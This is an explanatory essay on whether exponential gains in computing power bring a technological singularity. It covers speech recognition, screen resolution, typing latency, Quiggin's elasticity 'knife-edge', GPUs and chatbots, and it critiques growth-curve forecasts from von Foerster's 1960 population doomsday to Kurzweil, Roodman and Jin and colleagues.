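In 2010 the journalist Matt Thompson predicted that automatic transcription would soon be "fast, free, and decent", and he called that moment the Speakularity. Ten years later, in Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?*, the audio producer Wade Roush wrote that it seemed as far away as ever. He used automatic transcripts every day, but correcting one that was 94 per cent accurate could take almost as long as typing it from scratch, and he wanted just one or two percentage points more accuracy.

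He has since got them for clear speech, and anyone can download the software. One free model on the leaderboard, from Nvidia, transcribes an hour of audio in about a second on a data-centre processor, with an average error rate of about 6 per cent. IBM's careful transcribers needed 12 to 14 hours for each hour of conversation, not counting the time to check their work. A program that replaces days of paid labour can be worth having even if it makes mistakes. But dictating an email saves a minute at most, and the writer has to say it aloud in front of colleagues.

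## Did faster computers give consumers new abilities or better screens?

Faster computers gave consumers both new abilities and better screens, but until recently much of the added power went into improving things people could already do. Owners of home computers wrote letters, kept accounts and played games in the 1980s, and were still doing so thirty years later, with sharper screens, smoother graphics and easier menus. Sceptics conclude that exponential growth in computing power doesn't bring exponential change in daily life, and so gives little reason to expect a singularity. Their case has been weaker since 2022, when chatbots gave consumers a new ability that barely depends on better screens.

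### Less change than grandmother saw

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that he has seen less technological progress than his grandmother did. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, and in that time electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and computers arrived. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent over the same years. Nordmann, born in 1956, could cite mainly the information age and the birth-control pill. One of his readers set out to make the same argument but gave up when his list of changes since about 1957 grew too long. It included satellite navigation, body scanners, cash machines and container shipping. Neither man had a way to measure the importance of one invention against another.

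The essayist Freddie deBoer makes a similar case in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*. He is responding to a writer who claimed that the singularity was already here and mentioned that she was typing on an iPhone while looking at 3D images of her unborn children. DeBoer replies that doctors first used ultrasound on unborn babies in the 1950s, and that the 3D version has no advantage over the ordinary one for routine care. He adds that about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970 and just under 6 now, so most of the improvement came before the digital age. He is right if improvement is measured in lives saved, but the death rate fell by a little over 2 per cent a year between 1900 and 1970 and has fallen at about the same rate since. That steady progress now looks like stagnation because there are few deaths left to prevent.

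In *Singularity, Schmingularity* (2006), the programmer Ian Lance Taylor thought that computers and the internet had changed daily life less than television did, and that most other recent technology was "a steady refinement" of what people already had. He also explained why people may not notice how complicated technology has become. Someone can buy a child's plastic swimming pool in a shop without thinking about the oil well, the factory or the shipping company, and software interfaces hide complexity in the same way. Taylor allowed that one new technology, true artificial intelligence, could really speed up change, but he saw no reason to expect it soon.

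The computer scientist Nick Szabo blames the bottleneck between people and machines. Most human knowledge is nearly meaningless to a computer, and people can't make sense of most raw output. Programmers therefore spend most of their time on interfaces and data conversion, and much less on the calculations a program is written to do. If Szabo is right, the effort spent on interfaces is needed to make computers usable at all, which is a less damning explanation than a public taste for attractive graphics.

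### How many doublings does a screen need?

A sharper picture requires a computer to store and move more data. In 1987 IBM introduced a standard of 640 by 480 pixels in 16 colours, which takes 4 bits a pixel, or 0.15 megabytes for a full screen. A 4K screen has 3,840 by 2,160 pixels and usually 24 bits for each, or 25 megabytes. That is about 160 times as much data, because there are 27 times as many pixels and each takes 6 times as many bits. If the computer redraws the picture 60 times a second, it has to move 1.5 gigabytes a second instead of 9 megabytes.

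A 160-fold increase takes just over seven doublings, or less than fifteen years under Moore's law. From 1987 to 2017, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 33,000-fold. The extra pixels and colours account for a factor of 160, which leaves a factor of about 200 for everything else, so the sceptics can't support their claim with the number of pixels alone.

Each pixel also takes more computation than it used to. In 1987, a program put a letter on the screen by copying a small stored pattern. A modern computer smooths the letter's edges and blends overlapping windows, and in a game it calculates how light falls on every surface. This work has no natural limit, so nobody can say exactly how much of the remaining power went into it.

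### Larger programs and slower keys

Intel's processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, but Niklaus Wirth (1995), who designed the programming language Pascal, thought that bloated software was wasting much of the gain. Around 1970 a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes, and by 1995 programmers' editors needed a hundred times as much. Wirth insisted that, despite windows, menus and "pretty icons", an editor still did the same job of inserting, deleting and moving text. He wrote that modern software would be "utterly unusable" without much faster hardware.

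Wirth blamed companies that add almost any feature customers ask for, sell every feature to everyone and hurry to be first on the market. To show that these companies had a choice, he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, a complete system with windows, networking and document editors, in three years. Its core took up less than 200 kilobytes, not much more than one full-screen image under IBM's 1987 display standard. But people used the basic system entirely through text, and anyone who wanted icons had to add them. Wirth complained that customers can't tell essential features from ones that are nice to have, but an icon may well be essential for somebody who can't remember typed commands.

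The interface got worse in one respect, because it responded more slowly to typing. The programmer Dan Luu suspected that the computers he used felt slower than those of his childhood, so in 2017 he used a high-speed camera to measure the delay from when a key began to move until the screen had finished showing the letter. The table gives some of his results, which The Mac Observer, PC Gamer's *The latency problem* and the research lab Ink & Switch reprinted.

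| Computer | Year | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 |
| Custom-built PC, screen redrawn 165 times a second | 2014 | 50 |
| Commodore PET | 1977 | 60 |
| ThinkPad 13 with ChromeOS | 2017 | 70 |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | 100 |
| ThinkPad X1 Carbon with Windows | 2016 | 150 |
| PowerSpec G405 with Windows 10 | 2017 | 200 |

The PowerSpec's processor was as fast at single tasks as any on sale for most of 2017, but a letter took longer to get from its keyboard to its screen than a data packet takes to go round the world. The Apple IIe checks its keyboard 556 times a second, while modern keyboards are commonly checked 100 to 200 times. A modern computer then passes the keypress between several programs, each of which may have to wait its turn, and queues finished pictures before showing them. Luu estimated the queue on one machine at two and a half pictures. A faster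 processor does little to shorten these delays.

Luu tested typing, which needs almost no computing, so his results don't measure what newer machines do better. He also accepts that their complexity has benefits. The Apple IIe responds quickly partly because it runs one simple program, while a modern computer runs dozens at the same time. He argues that manufacturers neglected the delay because reviewers mostly measured how much work a machine could do. His results are a problem for the sceptics as well as the enthusiasts, because the sceptics held that consumers got smoother interfaces instead of new abilities, and for typing they often got neither.

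### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a response to Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin dismissed much of the book but took Moore's law seriously. If the law held for another twenty years, he argued, computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, so their contribution to economic growth would shrink to nothing. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had with music and photography, and those activities would start to improve as fast as computing.

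Quiggin's example of the second outcome was communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades before technical progress jumped to 70 per cent a year from around 1990. At that rate, connection speeds rise in fifteen years from a modem's 2,400 bits a second to about 7 million. Quiggin wrote that if most of the economy grew like that for even a few years, most current economic calculations would be irrelevant.

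Which outcome follows depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Spending is price times quantity, so if the elasticity has a constant value e, then

new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − e)

If the price of computing halves and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 41 per cent more computing but spend 29 per cent less on it. At an elasticity of 1.5, they buy almost three times as much and spend 41 per cent more. After ten halvings, spending falls to a thirty-second of its original level in the first case and grows 32-fold in the second. If computing started at 3 per cent of the economy, spending on it would end up at either about 0.1 per cent or 96 per cent of the economy's original size.

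Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because only an elasticity very close to 1 would allow the economy to keep growing at its usual rate of about 3 per cent. The condition is less strict than that suggests, because with an elasticity of 0.9 or 1.1, ten halvings of the price would only halve or double spending, which would look fairly stable over twenty years. Quiggin also thought the elasticity might stay near 1 if most problems turned out to resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. His own estimate in 2005 was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot".

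The economist J. W. Mason doubted that anybody could measure the price elasticity of demand for computers. In a comment on Quiggin's *Singularity review repost* (2012), he explained that official statistics count an improvement in quality as an increase in quantity. Suppose people buy a million machines at $1,000 each in two successive years, and statisticians judge the second year's machines to be 10 per cent better. They record that the quantity rose by 10 per cent and the price fell by about as much. This implies an elasticity of about 1, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

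Mason's figures show that the value of all the computers in the United States rose by only 3 per cent between 2001 and 2011, while the official quantity of computers rose by 133 per cent. These figures imply that the price fell by 56 per cent and that the elasticity was about 1.04. Almost all the recorded growth came from statisticians' estimates of improvements in quality, which reflect what a machine can do, whether or not its owner uses the extra power. Mason concluded that Quiggin's first outcome, in which computing becomes almost free and little else changes, was far more likely.

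Quiggin returned to the argument in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", where he said his old passage on elasticity was the part most relevant to the current debate. The following month he applied it to tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and sell their models' work, in a post that reuses the title *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). Tokens were becoming much cheaper and demand was growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to pay for the data centres. He found it "a bit more plausible" that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, in which case investors would lose most of their money. As evidence he linked to a chart of flattening spending on tokens, but said no one could tell for sure. A short flat stretch on a chart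 is weak evidence, as Fortner's article declaring speech recognition dead showed.

### When the interface is the ability

Some abilities exist only because of a good display. A map on a screen can show where its owner is standing and redraw the route after a wrong turn, which a paper map can't do. Video calls are a clearer case because most of the computing and data they need is for the picture. Uncompressed video of 640 by 480 pixels in full colour, at 30 pictures a second, takes 221 million bits a second. An ordinary connection may have only about a million bits a second to spare for a call, so both computers have to compress and rebuild the picture as the people talk. On a slower processor the call would break up or fail. Two deaf people who sign to each other need a smooth picture to have the conversation at all.

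Blind people have gained even more from what might look like interface improvements. In 1976, Kurzweil introduced a machine that covered a table-top and read printed pages aloud. A phone can now do the same and also read out its own menus. Kling's complaint about uncomfortable headsets also supports the point that interfaces affect what people can do, since people rarely use an ability that is awkward to access.

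Some old tasks also changed. One of Quiggin's readers pointed out in 2005 that digital cameras had given people more pictures of their children at a lower cost, and had made the pictures easier to edit, store and send. The reader added that even if nobody can improve bowling digitally, people may play on a games console instead. A list of unchanged tasks leaves out that kind of substitution.

Official statistics also miss a good deal of what consumers gain, because they value services at their price and many digital services are free. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much money they would accept to go without such a service for a year. In 2017 the median answer was about $17,500 for search engines and $3,600 for digital maps. The first figure is hard to take literally, since it is more than half of a typical American's yearly income, but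 the true value is surely well above zero. Radio and television broadcasts were free as well, so the statistics also missed part of what Nordmann's grandmother gained, and the survey doesn't settle the comparison with earlier generations.

### What gamers paid for

The demand for better graphics also produced chips that suit neural networks, a benefit almost none of the buyers had in mind. To draw a scene in a game, a computer repeats the same short calculation for millions of pixels, and gamers paid for chips that do many of these calculations at once. Neural networks also need huge numbers of identical multiplications and additions.

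In August 2012 the computer scientist John Mashey commented on Quiggin's repost that ordinary processors had been stuck at a clock speed of about 3 gigahertz for ten years. If the speed had doubled every two years, it would have reached nearly 100 gigahertz. He wrote that further gains had to come from doing many calculations in parallel, and that graphics processors were the most obvious case where this worked.

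Within weeks, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures for five to six days, using two Nvidia graphics cards made for games. Each entry could make five guesses about each test picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Other researchers soon adopted the method and the chips.

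In 2010, consumers used their graphics cards for better-looking games and not much else. Gamers' spending on the cards helped pay for the hardware on which deep learning took off, but no one could have predicted that from a survey of consumers' habits.

### Chatbots on an old screen

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, consumers have had a use for computing power that reverses the pattern the sceptics described. A chatbot's answers are mostly plain text, which IBM's 1987 screen could have shown, but producing them takes an enormous amount of calculation. Most of this happens in data centres, although some now happens at home. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about using a model with 27 billion parameters on his laptop. Such models are commonly stored at 4 bits per parameter to make them fit. At that size, the parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes, as much as the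 pixels of 540 4K screens.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, found that nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, and that 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. A chatbot can write a letter for someone, unlike a word processor, which only gave them a better tool for writing it. A sceptic could reply that people already got guidance, information and help with writing from search engines, libraries or patient friends, but somebody who has never learned to program can now ask for a small program and often get one that works.

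Most of these people pay nothing (OpenAI counted about 50 million subscribers in February, roughly one user in eighteen), so the official statistics have the same gap as before. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to Americans in 2024, many times what they paid for it. The estimate comes from asking people how much money they would accept to go without it for a month, so it has the same weakness as the earlier figures for search engines and maps.

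Physical tasks have changed much less. Quiggin noticed in 2005 that he could download shelves of books in minutes, but his printed copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. A haircut took as long as it had a century earlier. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who believes that the singularity has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson doesn't expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem, but he still unloads the dishwasher.

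## Can a growth curve show when a singularity will come?

A growth curve cannot show when a singularity will come, because curves with very different futures can fit the same past about equally well. The same measurements may fit steady exponential growth, the first half of an S-curve, or a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Several people have nonetheless calculated such a date, with results including 2025 and 13 November 2026.

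### When do the curves separate?

The table compares an exponential curve that starts at 1 with two logistic curves that start at the same value and almost the same growth rate but level off at 1,000 and 10,000. Each row gives all three values at the same moment.

| Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
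| 1,000 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |

When the exponential has grown a hundredfold, it is still only 10 per cent above the lower of the two logistic curves. If the measurements are uncertain by 10 per cent, which would be good accuracy for something like the world's total computing power, nobody can tell whether growth will stop at 1,000, stop at 10,000 or never stop.

Growth rates give a slightly earlier warning. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling the quantity has reached. A quantity that at first doubles every two years has a doubling time of 2.2 years at a tenth of the ceiling and four years at half. To catch the slowdown at a tenth of the ceiling, a forecaster would have to notice the change from 2.0 to 2.2 years and be sure it wasn't the result of one bad year.

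Forecasters can predict growth much better if they know its ceiling beforehand. No more than 100 per cent of households can own a telephone, so a market researcher can fit a logistic curve to telephone ownership quite early and get a sensible forecast. Nobody knows a comparable ceiling for machine intelligence.

A hyperbola is hard to recognise too. In the simplest case, a quantity that will become infinite in forty years is now growing by 2.5 per cent a year. In ten years it will have grown by 33 per cent, while an exponential with the same starting rate will have grown by 28 per cent. After 39 years the hyperbola will have reached 40 times its starting value, and the exponential 2.7 times.

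### Infinite population on a Friday

In November 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in Science. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for the past two thousand years. The article was partly a joke, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But the growth curve was based on real population data and fit them well.

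Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food, and this assumption leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions, which are better at overcoming whatever nature does to them, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people:

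growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a and k are constants to estimate from the data. Using 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, they found that k was 0.99. Since that is very close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and the solution is a hyperbola:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November. The authors gave the date an error range of plus or minus five and a half years, so they had picked one day from a window of eleven years.

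The next table compares the formula with the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.59 billion | 4.07 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.66 billion | 5.05 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
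| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.17 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.89 billion | 14.4% | 0.9% |

The formula's figure for 1960 was about 7 per cent too low, which is its typical error on the data it was derived from. The actual population then stayed above its predictions for more than thirty years. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that critics wrote to Science to call the article "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", but that textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited it into the 1980s, usually at face value. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose retrospective essay Nautilus describes, found that the hyperbola had been more accurate than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in Science titled "World Population: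 Still Ahead of Schedule".

The population was ahead of the forecast, but its growth had already stopped following the pattern the forecast relied on. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* puts the peak growth rate at 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after the article. From about 1975 the population grew more slowly than the formula required, but it was so far ahead by then that the total did not fall below the formula's until about 1994 (SciTechDaily says around 1993). For those almost twenty years, the forecast would still have seemed right to anyone who checked only the totals. By 2020 the formula's figure was 3.4 times the actual population, and for the middle of 2026 it gives about 480 billion people, compared with a UN projection of 8.3 billion.

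The curve fitted the past because, for most of history, better technology let more children survive, and more people then produced more technology. That link weakened when richer and better-educated parents began to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted a fall of about this size. They wrote that people would have to cut the birth rate by about half to keep their numbers constant, and they imagined a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". Some governments tried to control births, but parents' own choices caused much of the fall.

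Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

The length of the record made the forecast look safer than it was. The paper notes that it had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond its last data point, but nearly all of a hyperbola's growth takes place in that last 4 per cent. Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe, as the paper readily admits.

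They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors don't show that the forecast is right, because fits to the same hyperbola would close in on the same date whether or not the hyperbola continued. The date is also less certain than the published error range suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, reports that a doomsday around 2100 with k at 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

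### Ten gigahertz

Chip engineers had a much shorter record to extrapolate than von Foerster did, but they could measure it exactly. A processor's clock sets the pace of its work, and one gigahertz is a billion ticks a second. Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 0.066 gigahertz in 1993, and the Pentium 4 went on sale in November 2000 at up to 1.5 gigahertz. The speed had risen 23-fold, doubling about every twenty months. At that pace, Intel would have sold a ten-gigahertz processor in 2005.

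Around 2000 Intel predicted speeds of ten gigahertz or more by about 2010, which was lower than the trend implied but still far too high. The Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz at the end of 2004, and Intel cancelled the four-gigahertz version it had announced. Ordinary running speeds have stayed near four gigahertz since, although by 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts.

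Clock speeds had depended on Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A transistor that switches on and off uses power in proportion to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches a second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage too, to 70 per cent of what they were. Capacitance falls to 70 per cent and V² to 49 per cent, and because the transistor is smaller it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Multiplying these together gives 49 per cent, so each transistor uses about half the power. Twice as many of them now fit into the same area, which means that the chip gets faster and more complex without getting any hotter.

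Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage because a transistor is a switch that never shuts off the current completely. The leak grows about tenfold each time they lower the voltage at which the transistor switches by another 0.06 to 0.1 volts. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts around 1990 to a little over 1 volt by the mid-2000s, and going much lower would have wasted more power through leaks than it saved. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller transistor running at the higher speed its size allows uses as much power as the larger one did. A chip with twice as many transistors in the same area then gives off twice as much heat, and after three such doublings it gives off eight times as much.

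Engineers could still make transistors smaller, so they kept the clock speed roughly constant and used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. The first Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors. Apple's M3 Ultra of 2025, which joins two chips, has 184 billion, about 4,400 times as many. That works out to a doubling every two years, or every 2.2 years if we count only one of the two chips.

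In 2000 a forecaster could have drawn equally straight lines through clock speeds and transistor counts, and the data so far would not have shown which was about to level off. Extrapolating clock speed would have led the forecaster to expect processors running at more than 50,000 gigahertz by now. At that clock speed, light travels about six thousandths of a millimetre in one clock cycle, so a signal could not cross the chip in that time.

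The physics was a better warning than either line. In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then an Intel executive, told a conference of chip designers that if existing trends continued, the heat from each square centimetre of a chip would match a nuclear reactor's by 2005, a rocket nozzle's by 2010 and the surface of the sun's by 2015. He also extrapolated a curve, but he did so to show that the trends could not all continue.

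### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil answers the case of clock speed with his law of accelerating returns. Under this law, every technology follows its own S-curve, and as one levels off, another takes over and climbs further. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the result as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, which add up to exponential growth. On this view, clock speed was one curve in the chain, and parallel processing came next.

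Whether the chain of S-curves produces exponential growth depends on how quickly each new technology arrives and how much it improves performance. Suppose each technology takes ten years to improve performance tenfold and then levels off. Performance then grows exponentially, by a factor of ten billion over a century. If each technology instead takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, performance becomes infinite after exactly a hundred years. If each takes 10 per cent longer, performance grows by a factor of only about twenty million in a century, and growth keeps slowing after that. Kurzweil's law therefore depends on the timing and size of these gains, and he has to take both from the historical record.

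In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil calculated that the computing speed a fixed sum could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. He concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing. If so, the doubling time should now be well under a year. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the speed a fixed sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. They did not count the gains from less precise arithmetic, which have helped neural networks a lot. But on Kurzweil's own measure, price-performance kept growing exponentially without the acceleration he had found.

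Kurzweil also applies the law far beyond computing. According to Fisher and Severini, he traces it from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through the origin of life, brains and human technology to the singularity in the 2040s. He plots the time between such milestones against how long ago they occurred, and the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

One reason to distrust this line is that people know and care more about recent events. Suppose somebody lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history appears to accelerate towards an infinite rate of change at about the date of the list. A scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have found a singularity due around 1500. Kurzweil tried to avoid this kind of bias by pooling fifteen lists from different sources,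 but their compilers all lived at about the same time.

Some of Kurzweil's lists of milestones came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of his sharpest critics. In a 2002 paper, Modis combined thirteen sets of milestones from the history of the universe into a single set of 28. He assumed that they were all equally important and used the time between them to measure how fast complexity was growing. Both an exponential and a logistic curve could be drawn through the result. Modis preferred the logistic, partly because it fit better and partly because he thinks nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. On his curve, the rate of change in people's lives has already peaked and will decline from now on, which is the opposite of what Kurzweil concluded from much of the same evidence.

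Modis also objects to Kurzweil's talk of the "knee" of the exponential curve, the point where it seems to turn sharply upwards. An exponential has no such point. If a quantity doubles every two years, a graph of the first twenty years looks flat for most of its width and bends near the right-hand edge. When the graph is extended to forty years, the bend appears near the new right-hand edge, and the curve around year twenty looks flat.

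In 2021 Modis checked whether new milestones had kept pace with the exponential trend. The trend predicted five in the previous twenty years, each as important as the internet, the transistor or nuclear energy, and he couldn't find any. This is a fair test in principle because the prediction is definite. But Modis judged importance himself, and many people would now count large language models as a milestone. His own curve, which covers the whole history of the universe, also has odd consequences, including that the universe is about halfway through its life.

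Fisher and Severini show that the idea is much older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on coal output, which he estimated was doubling about every ten years. He later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. At Adams's rate, coal output would have risen almost 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it rose about twelvefold. Kurzweil could say that Adams picked one technology and mistook its S-curve for the whole chain of successive technologies. That is probably right, but Adams could not have known it at the time.

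### Is the economy speeding up?

Measuring output avoids the need to choose milestones. If machines were about to set off runaway growth, some sign of it should appear in the national accounts, and in 2015 the economist William Nordhaus looked for one. In his model, growth takes off if information technology can replace labour and other conventional inputs easily enough. As with Quiggin's knife-edge, the outcome depends on whether spending on computing rises or falls as computing gets cheaper.

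Nordhaus tested several predictions of the model. Consumers should shift their spending towards the goods whose prices are falling fastest. Productivity and wages should grow faster, and the owners of capital (which includes computers and software) should receive a rising share of national income. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share had risen in the United States, as predicted, but so slowly that a takeoff would be about a century or more away. He concluded that the singularity was not near, but did not give a date with an error range.

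Nordhaus did this work before language models became widely useful, so his figures are dated. His tests are also better at detecting a takeoff in progress than one that is decades away. In the simplest hyperbolic model, the economy grows by only 2.5 per cent a year when it is forty years from infinite output, by 5 per cent at twenty years and by 10 per cent at ten. An economist who saw ordinary growth could therefore rule out a singularity in the next few years but not one in 2060.

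In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, got a very different answer by fitting a model to estimates of the world's total output since 10,000 BCE. Like von Foerster's formula, the model lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger, but it also includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures. In the best fit, an explosion of output was all but inevitable, with a median date of 2047.

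Roodman reported that most of the historical figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model would have predicted from the preceding data. This agreement is, if anything, too close, because only about a fifth of the figures should fall in that band if the model has the right amount of randomness. The oldest figures are also rough reconstructions, since no one measured the world's output in 5000 BCE.

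The world economy grew by almost 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 and has averaged a little over 3 per cent since, so the last half-century doesn't look like the lead-up to explosive growth. If output followed the simplest hyperbola towards a singularity in 2047, it would be growing by nearly 5 per cent a year in 2026 and by 10 per cent in 2037. Growth of 10 per cent would be hard to miss, so in about ten years people will know much more about whether this forecast is on course.

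Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, which would contradict physics. When he added limited natural resources to the model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He took the fit as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might depart from smooth growth in either direction. Naudé (2026) takes a gloomier view in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, arguing that the industrial revolution, which he says began around 1700, opened a terminal phase of human existence. He compares the growth spiral that followed to the way cancers develop in stages.

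The most useful explanation of the slowdown is in *1960* (Slate Star Codex Abridged), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that the world was on course for a singularity until about 1960. Until then, more wealth supported more people, who had more ideas, which created more wealth. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, so that wealth no longer led to more people. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop, since money can buy more computers, and if computers can do research, more wealth would again mean more researchers. His argument explains how a hyperbola could fit growth for thousands of years, fail for sixty and later fit again. But whether growth would take off depends on how quickly research gets harder, which can't be determined from a curve of past output.

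### Counting AI systems

Population and output are indirect evidence about AI. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted curves to the field itself, using a count of well-known AI systems that runs from 1950 to 2023. They assumed that AI grows in waves, each of which follows a logistic curve, and added the curves together:

number of systems = a₀ + the sum of aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)) over all the waves

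For each wave, a is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (when growth is fastest), and w sets how long the wave lasts. The fit gave these values for the whole field.

| Wave | Ceiling, in systems | Midpoint | Approximate span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 15 | 1957 | 1950–1965 |
| From expert systems to early neural networks | 63 | 1993 | 1967–2020 |
| Deep learning | 1,665 | 2024 | 2009–2040 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that AI is now developing at its fastest and that the deep-learning wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless somebody makes a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future. A second count, of AI papers posted in an online archive since 2008, gave a midpoint of late 2024 and a span of 2014 to 2036. Fits to the number of internet users and of transistors on graphics processors both level off after 2035, which Jin and colleagues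 take as a sign that data and hardware will run short.

The spans in the table measure how long each wave lasts. They are not error ranges, so the range from 2009 to 2040 can't be used to judge how wrong the midpoint of 2024 might be. Jin and colleagues do draw a 95 per cent confidence band around their forecast, but they calculate it by assuming that the curve has the right shape, which is in dispute.

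They tested the shape of their curve by comparing it with four others. It fitted clearly better than an ordinary exponential, explaining 99.96 per cent of the variation in the count against 94.5 per cent for the exponential. The log-periodic power law, a curve that oscillates as it steepens and breaks down at a critical date, did almost as well as theirs. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used curves of this kind in 2001 to predict a singularity in population and economic output in 2052, give or take ten years.

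The Akaike information criterion compares curves by rewarding a close fit and penalising extra parameters, with lower scores being better. For the field as a whole, the sum of logistic curves, which levels off, scored 168.55, and the log-periodic power law, which ends in a singularity, scored 168.88. Statisticians generally ignore differences of less than about 2, so by this measure the two curves fit seventy years of data equally well. The logistic curves scored clearly better on the number of systems from universities, with 87 against 157 for the power law, and better by smaller margins on systems from companies and on joint projects.

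The data also stop before the turning point. The midpoint of the deep-learning wave is in mid-2024, but the last count is for 2023, when the wave had reached about 42 per cent of its fitted ceiling. Jin and colleagues had to infer the coming slowdown from slight changes in a curve that was still getting steeper. A similar fit in 2005 would have shown a mature field approaching its limit, with no sign of a third wave 26 times the size of the second. Their forecast assumes no breakthroughs, and they say each earlier wave began before the previous one ended.

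The forecast depends on which quantity is chosen, as it did with clock speed and transistors. A count of well-known systems gives a checkers program from the 1950s the same weight as GPT-4. The count could level off while AI keeps improving, either because each system costs more to build or because one general model does the work of dozens of specialised ones. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has kept rising steeply since the supposed midpoint.

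## Why do large gains in computing power often bring small gains in results?

Large gains in computing power often bring small gains in results because many problems need several times more calculation for each step of improvement, and faster calculation speeds up only part of most jobs. In chess, the best-measured example, programs improved at a steady pace for decades but needed exponentially more computing power to do it. Kurzweil and others expect a singularity largely because computing power grows so fast, so their forecasts depend on how much that growth improves what machines can do.

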